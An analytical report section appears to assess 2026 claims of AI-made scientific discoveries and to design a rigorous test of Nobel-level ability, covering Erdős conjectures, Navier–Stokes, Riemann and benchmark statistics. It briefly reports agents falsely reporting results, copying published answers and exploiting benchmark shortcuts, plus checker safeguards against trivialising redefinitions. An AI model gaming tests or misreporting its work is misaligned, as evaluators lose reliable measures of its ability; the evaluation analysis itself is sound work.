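A new discovery would be the most direct evidence that a system can make discoveries. It also avoids the contamination that makes rediscovery hard to test. AI developers claimed many discoveries in 2026, mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But even a real discovery may be weak evidence of ability if people supplied the crucial idea or if it was one success among thousands of attempts.

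### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, an exam from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its problems are difficult even for specialists, but each has a known answer that a program can check. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing about one. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on the original problems. Epoch now considers the tier saturated.

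In the same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved by August. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed or popularised them all. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 that were still open. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

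GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Over all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed-budget run. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists every success.

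| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two of the conjectures every time and never solved most of the others. Its chance of success therefore varied between conjectures rather than being 3% for each, and another fixed-budget run would probably give much the same score.

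Conjecture 1 concerns sets in which every choice of numbers has a different total. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős, who began working on the problem in 1931, conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians later found sets in which it is about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough. Its first disproof came during the fixed-budget run but cost $405, so Epoch did not count it.

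The contrast with Tier 4 shows that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers doesn't mean a system can solve a typical open problem. The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty and format, so we can't conclude that open problems require a special ability that Astra lacks.

Every Tier 4 problem had a solution before it entered the exam, whereas Bloom chose conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle, often for decades. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter, keeping questions that models had failed to answer. Choosing problems that people haven't solved sets the human baseline at zero by construction. A Fields Medal winner with three days and $300 of computing would almost certainly also score zero, so 3% isn't low by human standards.

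Tier 4 also requires only an answer, whereas Lean requires a complete proof. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, on unit distances, in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove an established theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system could therefore find the right argument but run out of money before it finished formalising it.

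The First Proof project gives some idea of how much difficulty and format matter. Its organisers used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and accepted proofs in ordinary language. Expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the problems. Like the solutions to the Erdős conjectures, these solutions were not in the training data, so novelty alone can't explain Astra's 3%.

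The score also soon became outdated. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones and a few basic axioms, so the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or understanding. Epoch's checker also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, rejects extra assumptions, and stops a system from redefining a term to make the claim trivial. Checking proofs this way avoids the unreliability of model judges and the false reporting that ruined most of the agents' papers in *Into the Unknown*.

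People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the density of a set, where "density" has several possible definitions. An AI agent proved that the answer is no under one definition and yes under another, and the problem is still open under a third. Lean accepts both proofs, and only a mathematician can decide which question Erdős meant.

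A valid Lean proof also doesn't establish that the written explanation published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

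### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can undergo a *blowup*, in which its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offers $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that a blowup can happen. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean.

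According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem and reached their solution in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part, at a cost in the millions of dollars.

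In OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, an outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem statement allows such a force, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole. Many mathematicians care more about what happens without a force, so a Lean proof can match the official statement exactly without answering the question that interests specialists most. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

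The theorem itself now has considerable support. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the proof was technically correct, but had learned little from it because the paper was hard to read.

However, the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean version. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it are different. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't confirm that the paper's proof is correct, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes that the Lean code does solve the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics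 does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the 166-page paper needs the same peer review as any other.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a blowup with no outside force. They had not yet released the data needed to check a key step, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim.

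### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the agents used on Navier–Stokes.

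Two of the best-known results did not follow the standard procedure, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. The other proves the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a special class of geometric objects. People also edited the write-up on the zeta function to make it easier to read.

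If each group of results corresponded to one problem, the success rate would be 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%. This figure is rough because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI published only results it judged significant. Its significance also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, since solving 9% of problems that specialists had worked on for decades would be far more impressive than solving 9% of obscure ones.

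Many of the results have formal proofs in Lean, which removes the risk of a false proof, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain errors. Errors are a greater concern when a model attempts thousands of problems. Suppose it solves 5% of 4,000 problems, or 200, and writes a convincing but false proof for only 2% of the remaining 3,800, or 76. About 28% of its apparent solutions would then be false.

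OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can replicate it with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He is questioning how the model found the proofs, which Lean can't check, rather than whether they are correct.

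### Proofs that nobody has read

Later claims depended even more on proof checkers. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code expressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

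On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, the organisations that develop Lean and support Mathlib, its main library, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that these organisations ran the proof through several independent checkers in case one had a bug.

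Mathematicians wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a version for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

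### A repeated pattern near an enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and its experiments are slow and only partly informative, as Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Anthropic's first claim of a biological discovery is therefore harder to assess than a mathematical one.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory in which Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' findings in experiments. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

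The comparison angered some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange genes near repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports them, because the 2020 Nobel Prize went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for turning it into a gene-editing tool, not to the biologists who first noticed the repeats. To repeat that success, Anthropic's scientists would have to work out what the enzyme does and then make it do something useful.

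The pattern may not have been new to everyone either. The New York Times reported in September that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the agents at best independently rediscovered something a few specialists already knew. The group's statement doesn't establish that its findings reached the agents. Settling that would require knowing what the group told Claude and whether any of it could have entered the agents' training or instructions.

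### Questions to ask about a discovery

These cases suggest questions to ask about any claimed discovery: who chose the problem, what humans contributed, how many attempts failed, who verified the result, and whether specialists use it.

OpenAI's researchers chose Navier–Stokes and the other open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be next. The system therefore didn't need to be good at choosing problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test that skill either. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover what the important intermediate results are than to prove them.

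People's contributions to an AI system's result can be hard to see when they come from the published literature. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. When OpenAI announced ten further advances in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting relied on recent ideas without citing them properly.

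The origins of the Navier–Stokes proof are still in dispute. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier suggested using an outside force to produce a blowup. Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with AI, applied this approach to the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts. OpenAI denied that it had and said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora thinks the proof resembles Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method only superficially, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. If he is right, the system's argument was more original than it first seemed.

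The number of failed attempts affects how well we should expect the system to do on its next problem, though not whether a given proof is correct. In the effort that produced the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and announced one solution at the time. For the ten August results, OpenAI's Noam Brown admitted that attempts on other major problems had failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many. In biology, a useful count would include every pattern that agents flagged and the laboratory then rejected.

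Verification is most convincing when outsiders do it against a target they set beforehand, as with the Riemann proof. The verification of OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim is weaker because OpenAI convened the committee and other mathematicians can't yet read the written proof.

Even a verified result may not matter much to specialists. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days of one earlier AI result. That is strong evidence that the earlier result contained a useful idea.

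### Whether the AI system is the discoverer

AI companies increasingly present their systems as making discoveries, rather than as instruments like microscopes. The strongest case for this view is a proof that one agent produces from one prompt, because the person does little more than ask the question. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude is a less clear case. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the search over about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he did not yet understand all of the proof.

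MIT Technology Review also describes the opposing view, that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing collection of tools. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and every Lean proof relies on software and definitions that people wrote. But if relying on other people's work ruled out any credit for the AI, it would also rule out credit for Halzen, who relied on earlier physicists and a large team and still won the Nobel Prize.

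A test of ability can consider what would have happened if someone had replaced one of the contributors, without settling who deserves credit. If another competent mathematician could have taken Alpöge's place, but last year's model could not have taken Claude's, the proof would be good evidence of Claude's ability. FrontierMath Erdős provides part of this comparison, since Astra solved two conjectures under conditions in which four other models solved none. Nobody has made this comparison for Navier–Stokes. Brown guesses that having thousands of agents work together accounted for less than 10% of the success, but OpenAI hasn't compared the full group with a smaller one. If humans and AI together made a prize-winning discovery, as Clark forecasts, it would need the same kind of analysis before it could be strong evidence of the AI's ability.

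### A public list of open problems

The Scientific Challenge Atlas could make some of these questions easier to answer outside pure mathematics. It is a public list of open problems that AI systems might solve with existing data. Dnews reports that Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan and Jason Pruet of OpenAI helped create it. The first four problems are in physics. One is related to combining quantum mechanics with gravity and involves a calculation with more than three million integrals.

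The creators estimate that solving the four problems would take about 1 to 10 billion tokens, or up to about a billion hours of supercomputer time. They based these estimates on having agents reproduce published results, then extrapolated to new ones. They admit that this extrapolation is very uncertain for problems at the limit of what current systems can do. They hope to see solutions within six to twelve months.

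The Atlas, unlike Bloom's list, includes problems that AI systems helped to choose. Its creators asked hundreds of agents to search for questions that seemed important and solvable. This is a rare chance to test how well AI systems choose problems, but a few successes wouldn't be enough. Someone would also have to record the failures and compare the agents' suggestions with problems that physicists had picked for the same purpose.

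## What the cases have in common and how to test the claim

To support a claim of Nobel-level ability, a test would have to meet at least five requirements, and none of the seven kinds of evidence meets all of them. The content must be new to the system, so that it can't recall the answers. Top researchers must attempt the same tasks. The tasks must require research judgement. The graders must be independent of the developer and of the system. The evaluator must also know how many attempts were made to get the reported successes.

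| Kind of evidence | Unseen content | Baseline of top researchers | Needs research judgement | Independent grading | Known denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with fixed answers | Partly: many questions are public | No | Hardly | Yes, though some keys are wrong | Yes |
| Problems drawn from research | Partly: some problems are public | No | A little | Partly: OpenAI's own model marks FrontierScience | Yes |
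| Forecasts and research ideas | Yes, if the results postdate the model | No: ordinary specialists | Partly | Mostly: experiments or blind reviewers decide | Yes |
| Data analysis | Only with synthetic or altered data | No | Partly | Mostly: answer keys | Yes |
| Open research projects | Yes | No | Mostly, though people set the question | Partly: one judge was also a contestant | Yes |
| Rediscovered breakthroughs | Only for models trained on old text | No: only the original discoverer | Yes, if the question gives nothing away | Yes, as proposed | Unclear: few attempts so far |
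| New discoveries | Usually | No | Partly: people chose most problems | Strong in mathematics, weak in biology | Rarely |

No benchmark has a yes in the column for top researchers. The people who took these tests were mostly doctoral students, PhD holders and other specialists, and several benchmarks have no human scores. This is the most serious gap, because we can't tell whether an AI system matches top researchers without their results, even with better answer keys or harder questions.

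### Easy to grade or close to research

A computer can mark a written exam in seconds. The papers in *Into the Unknown* are much closer to real research but harder to grade, and the model judge and the scientists agreed on the papers' quality and impact only 69% of the time. Most designers choose tasks that are easy to grade. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover the recent benchmarks for agents.

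Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, trace the difficulty to how hard it is to get feedback on a system's errors and how complete that feedback is. Their main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a candidate material takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and chemists must then interpret their measurements.

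A benchmark could quickly and objectively score candidate materials by their calculated conductivity, but a battery maker would also need a material that survives contact with the electrodes and can be produced in a factory. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, used a stability calculation to search for new crystals and predicted 2.2 million. Bisht and colleagues report that Cheetham and Seshadri later judged the predictions by novelty, usefulness and whether anyone could make them, and that the overwhelming majority failed at least one criterion.

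The trade-off applies only partly to mathematics, because Lean can grade a solution to a problem that nobody has solved. This is why Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. But Lean can't grade the choice of problem, which is also part of mathematical research.

In other sciences, an evaluator could narrow the gap by commissioning experiments and keeping the results secret. Solvers would receive the earlier data, decide what to investigate, and predict the secret results. Their predictions would be easier to grade than a full paper, but the test would miss any discovery that the experiments weren't designed to detect.

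### Two benchmarks that seem to contradict each other

Even a well-graded benchmark can mislead people who take its score as a measure of a broader ability. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, complain of conflicting results about whether AI can reproduce published research. Agents succeed on CORE-Bench Hard but do poorly on ReplicationBench. Bisht and colleagues call the two benchmarks "methodologically similar" and conclude that at least one of them does not measure the intended ability.

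That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two benchmarks set different tasks. CORE-Bench Hard gives the agent a paper's code and data, and the agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the data from an astrophysics paper and the paper's text with its key results removed, but no code, so the agent has to write the program itself. One of the easiest of the 111 tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest, which might take an expert weeks, is to rebuild a method for calculating gravitational forces and measure its error.

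Both benchmarks could be accurate, because a student who can run her supervisor's program may be unable to write it from his paper. The benchmarks' results also differed much less when the agents had similarly simple software.

| Model | CORE-Bench Hard | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 18% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 16% |

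The CORE-Bench scores in this comparison come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a basic *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). GPT-5 scored 84.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark when it used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from comparing a good scaffold on one benchmark with a basic one on the other.

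The corrected version comes from *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). On the same 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the basic scaffold and 94.9% with Codex CLI, while Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with the basic scaffold (100%) than with Anthropic's own Claude Code (92.3%). Bisht and colleagues argue that scaffolds matter little, citing a study in which the scaffold explained 1.5% of the variation in success and the underlying model explained 41.4%. But averaging over models can hide large effects that point in opposite directions. A fair test should let each developer choose its scaffold before seeing any problems.

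Differences between sciences are less likely to explain the gap. Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 CORE-Bench tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, and GPT-5 with Codex CLI scored 89.5% on them. The choice of papers may matter more. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its papers from a site for projects that are already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

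CORE-Bench Hard had other faults that took a long time to appear because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, including tasks where the answer was already in a file. Evaluators of a new test should therefore expect to read the agents' logs and correct problems afterwards, under rules that apply equally to human solvers.

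### Choosing the claim and the problems

A national academy of sciences that wants to test a system against Anthropic's definition should first state which reading of the claim it is testing. The task reading fits the definition best, so the academy might announce that it will compare the system's work with that of leading researchers given the same problems, time and tools.

The academy should then fix a list of disciplines, such as biology, chemistry, physics, medicine, earth science, mathematics, computer science and engineering. If the developer drew up the list, it could count algebra, geometry and number theory as three disciplines and pass mostly on mathematics.

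Bean and colleagues recommend drawing a benchmark's problems at random, or at random within set categories, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used either method. The academy could ask several hundred laboratories to list every problem they plan to start in the coming year, then draw from the lists. It should keep problems that current models can solve, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, which removed them.

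Some problems on such lists will turn out to have no answer, or none worth the effort. The academy should keep these to test whether solvers know when to stop. It should also set some tasks that provide only a dataset, a budget and a broad subject, so that the solver has to choose the question. Bisht and colleagues argue that people currently choose the question before the agent starts.

The academy must keep the problems secret and unaltered. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a problem. Keeping the problems from the developer is harder, since anyone who uses a commercial model normally sends them to the developer's servers. The academy could run the system on its own machines or use each problem on only one generation of systems.

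Evaluators can also check how often the system can guess the answer. When Ye and colleagues stopped their agents from running code, the agents got under 9% of the answers right. When the researchers left the published results in the papers, some agents copied the numbers, which raised their scores by 15 to 20 points or more.

### Recruiting the researchers

Nobel laureates are the obvious baseline, but the academy would struggle to recruit enough of them, and many did their prize-winning work long ago. The academy could include the laureates who are willing and also ask specialists to nominate active researchers whose recent work they consider worthy of the prize.

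A benchmark that compares AI systems with Nobel laureates should also test ordinary professors and doctoral students. If the laureates scored no higher than the students, the problems would not be measuring whatever sets laureates apart, and a system that matched the laureates' scores would have shown little about Nobel-level ability. No benchmark among the seven kinds of evidence includes this comparison. It would also help reveal whether top researchers took the test seriously, since a busy laureate might spend only an afternoon on a problem that takes 40 hours.

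*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting human baselines. A workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), reviewed 113 existing baselines and identified shortcomings in their methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, calls for evaluators to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

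Giving human researchers and the AI system equal tools requires deciding whether the researchers may use AI assistants. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced results from published papers about twice as fast when they worked with an AI agent. Leading researchers with agents would presumably set a higher standard than leading researchers alone. Anthropic's definition compares the system with laureates, so the main comparison group should work without AI assistants. A second group that uses them would show whether the system adds anything to what researchers with AI assistants can already do.

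Equal time is also ambiguous, because a system that works 50 times as fast as a person could attempt a 40-hour problem 50 times before the deadline. The academy could let each side work as it likes within the deadline and a stated budget, but accept only one answer. If the system could submit several, it could benefit from luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22% on ReplicationBench and would have scored 39% if Ye and colleagues had counted only its best attempts, but a researcher without the answer key wouldn't know which attempts were best.

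### Grading the work and counting the attempts

The graders should not know whether a person or a system wrote each report. An editor could put every report into the same format, and two specialists could grade each one, with a third to settle disagreements. The academy should also ask graders to guess who wrote each report. If they are usually right, the grading was not blind, and favouritism towards either side could affect the result.

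Replacing the specialists with models from another company might not make the grading independent. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, suggestions for the same materials science paper had an average similarity of 0.64 when they came from different companies' models and 0.72 when they came from the same model. Suggestions for different papers averaged 0.39. Models that suggest similar ideas may also judge ideas similarly, though the experiment did not test the models as judges or include GPT-6 Astra.

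Before anyone starts work, the academy should publish its analysis plan. The plan should state the passing score, the largest deficit that still counts as a match, and how crashes and refusals will be treated. The academy should also commit to reporting the points earned, because all-or-nothing grading can make moderate shortfalls look like total failure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly fixes in advance how large a difference to ignore when deciding whether two models behave alike.

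Registration can also provide the denominator. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists record every hypothesis in a public database before testing it. Researchers often find this tedious, but an agent's software can do it automatically. The academy could require the same for every run on its problems, including runs that crash.

Finally, it should keep all the reports and regrade a sample after five and ten years. When Dan Shechtman found the first evidence of quasicrystals in 1982, accepted theory ruled out the symmetry he saw, and other chemists were hostile for several years. Graders in 1982 might well have failed him, though he won the chemistry prize 29 years later. GNoME shows the opposite risk, since its predictions looked much better before specialists examined their practical use. Regrading would show whether the graders had systematically undervalued surprising work, though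 it couldn't correct the original announcement.

### What zero successes can show

No agent in *Into the Unknown* met every condition on any of its 15 projects. If a system has a probability *p* of succeeding on each project and the outcomes are independent, its chance of failing all 15 is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

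*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Zero successes is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18% for each agent separately, using a one-sided 95% bound. If leading researchers would meet every condition on 15% of such projects, the agents might already match them. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to push the bound below 5%, and 299 to push it below 1%.

The bound is tighter, at about 4.3%, for the four models that solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Both calculations treat the problems as a random sample from some larger set, but the scientists and mathematicians chose them deliberately, so the bounds may not hold for research in general.

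### How many problems a comparison needs

Showing that a system matches experts takes more evidence than showing that it sometimes succeeds. Suppose the academy will accept a system that is no more than 10 points worse than the experts, and that experts solve about half the problems. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is exactly 10 points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The number of problems for each side is then

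n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 392

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 2.5% and 80%. The two products are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result for the experts and for the system. OpenAI estimates that a GeneBench-Pro problem takes 20 to 40 hours. At that rate, the experts would need 7,840 to 15,680 hours in each field.

The test would need only about 174 problems if the system were really five points better than the experts. The choice of a 10-point margin matters just as much. With a 20-point margin, 98 problems would be enough, but a system that solved 32% where laureates solved 50% would then count as a match.

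The academy can also save work by giving both sides the same problems and comparing their results one problem at a time. A very hard problem tends to defeat both sides, so it says little about which is better, and this *paired* analysis removes that source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two models, and they apply equally to a model and a person. If the results of the two sides have a correlation of *r*, the academy needs about 392 × (1 − *r*) problems. (Miller's own worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

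| Design | Problems per field | Expert hours per field |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 392 | 7,840 to 15,680 |
| Paired, correlation 0.2 | 314 | 6,280 to 12,560 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 196 | 3,920 to 7,840 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, because they improve precision without requiring more questions. The gain in precision might be small here, because questions that are hard for one language model are often hard for another but may not be hard for a chemist.

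Running the system several times on each problem can also reduce the number of problems needed, and another run costs far less than another expert. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of solving a problem varies evenly from 0 to 100% across problems. If that held here and the experts' and the system's chances had a correlation of 0.5, the academy would need about 327 problems with one run on each, but only 196 if it averaged many runs. Unlike picking the best run, averaging doesn't give the system extra chances to succeed.

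Using too few experts would cancel these gains. If 20 experts each solved 20 problems, and any two results by the same expert had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the experts' average score would be 2.9 times as large as the formula assumes. Miller found that ignoring correlation within groups of results can make a standard error look a third of its true size. A hundred experts with four problems each would give a much more reliable baseline for the same number of hours.

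### What counts as most disciplines

Even with enough problems in every field, an average across fields could give the wrong answer. Suppose a system leads the experts by 30 points in mathematics, computer science and physics, but trails them by 10 points in the other five fields. Its average lead is

(3 × 30 − 5 × 10) / 8 = 5 points

Yet it matches the experts in only three of the eight fields, because the academy set the cutoff at a deficit of 10 points. This pattern is quite likely, because AI systems have improved fastest where computers can check the answers.

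"Most disciplines" therefore needs its own rule. The academy could require the system to pass separately in at least five of the eight fields. A system that equalled the experts in every field, with an 80% chance of passing in each, would meet this rule about 94% of the time. It would pass in all eight only 17% of the time, so requiring a pass in every field would be too strict.

The rule also creates extra chances for a false pass. If a system is far ahead in four fields and exactly 10 points behind in the other four, it needs only one false pass, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁴, or nearly 10%. The academy could reduce this to 2.5% by allowing a false-pass rate of only 0.625% in each field, which would raise the unpaired requirement from 392 problems to about 558.

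The academy should still publish the result for every field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends separate results for qualities such as correctness, novelty, calibration and the amount of human help, because a single score can hide important trade-offs. For example, *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for writing research papers on machine learning theory, notes that one system can do well on GPQA or FrontierScience and still write papers with poor evidence, while another produces orderly papers but reasons well only about a narrow range of problems.

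### Whether the test would cost too much

Leading researchers have little time to sit exams, and the test would need many hours from them. With the stricter false-pass rate and a paired correlation of 0.5, testing eight fields would require about 2,230 problems and 45,000 to 89,000 expert hours. Before grading, that would cost $9 million to $18 million at OpenAI's assumed rate of $200 an hour, or $45 million to $89 million at $1,000 an hour, which is perhaps a more realistic price for potential laureates.

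Large AI companies can afford these sums, and so can governments that want to plan around the forecast. IceCube alone received $250 million from the US National Science Foundation. If the academy recruited 100 researchers in each field, each researcher would work for about one and a half to three weeks.

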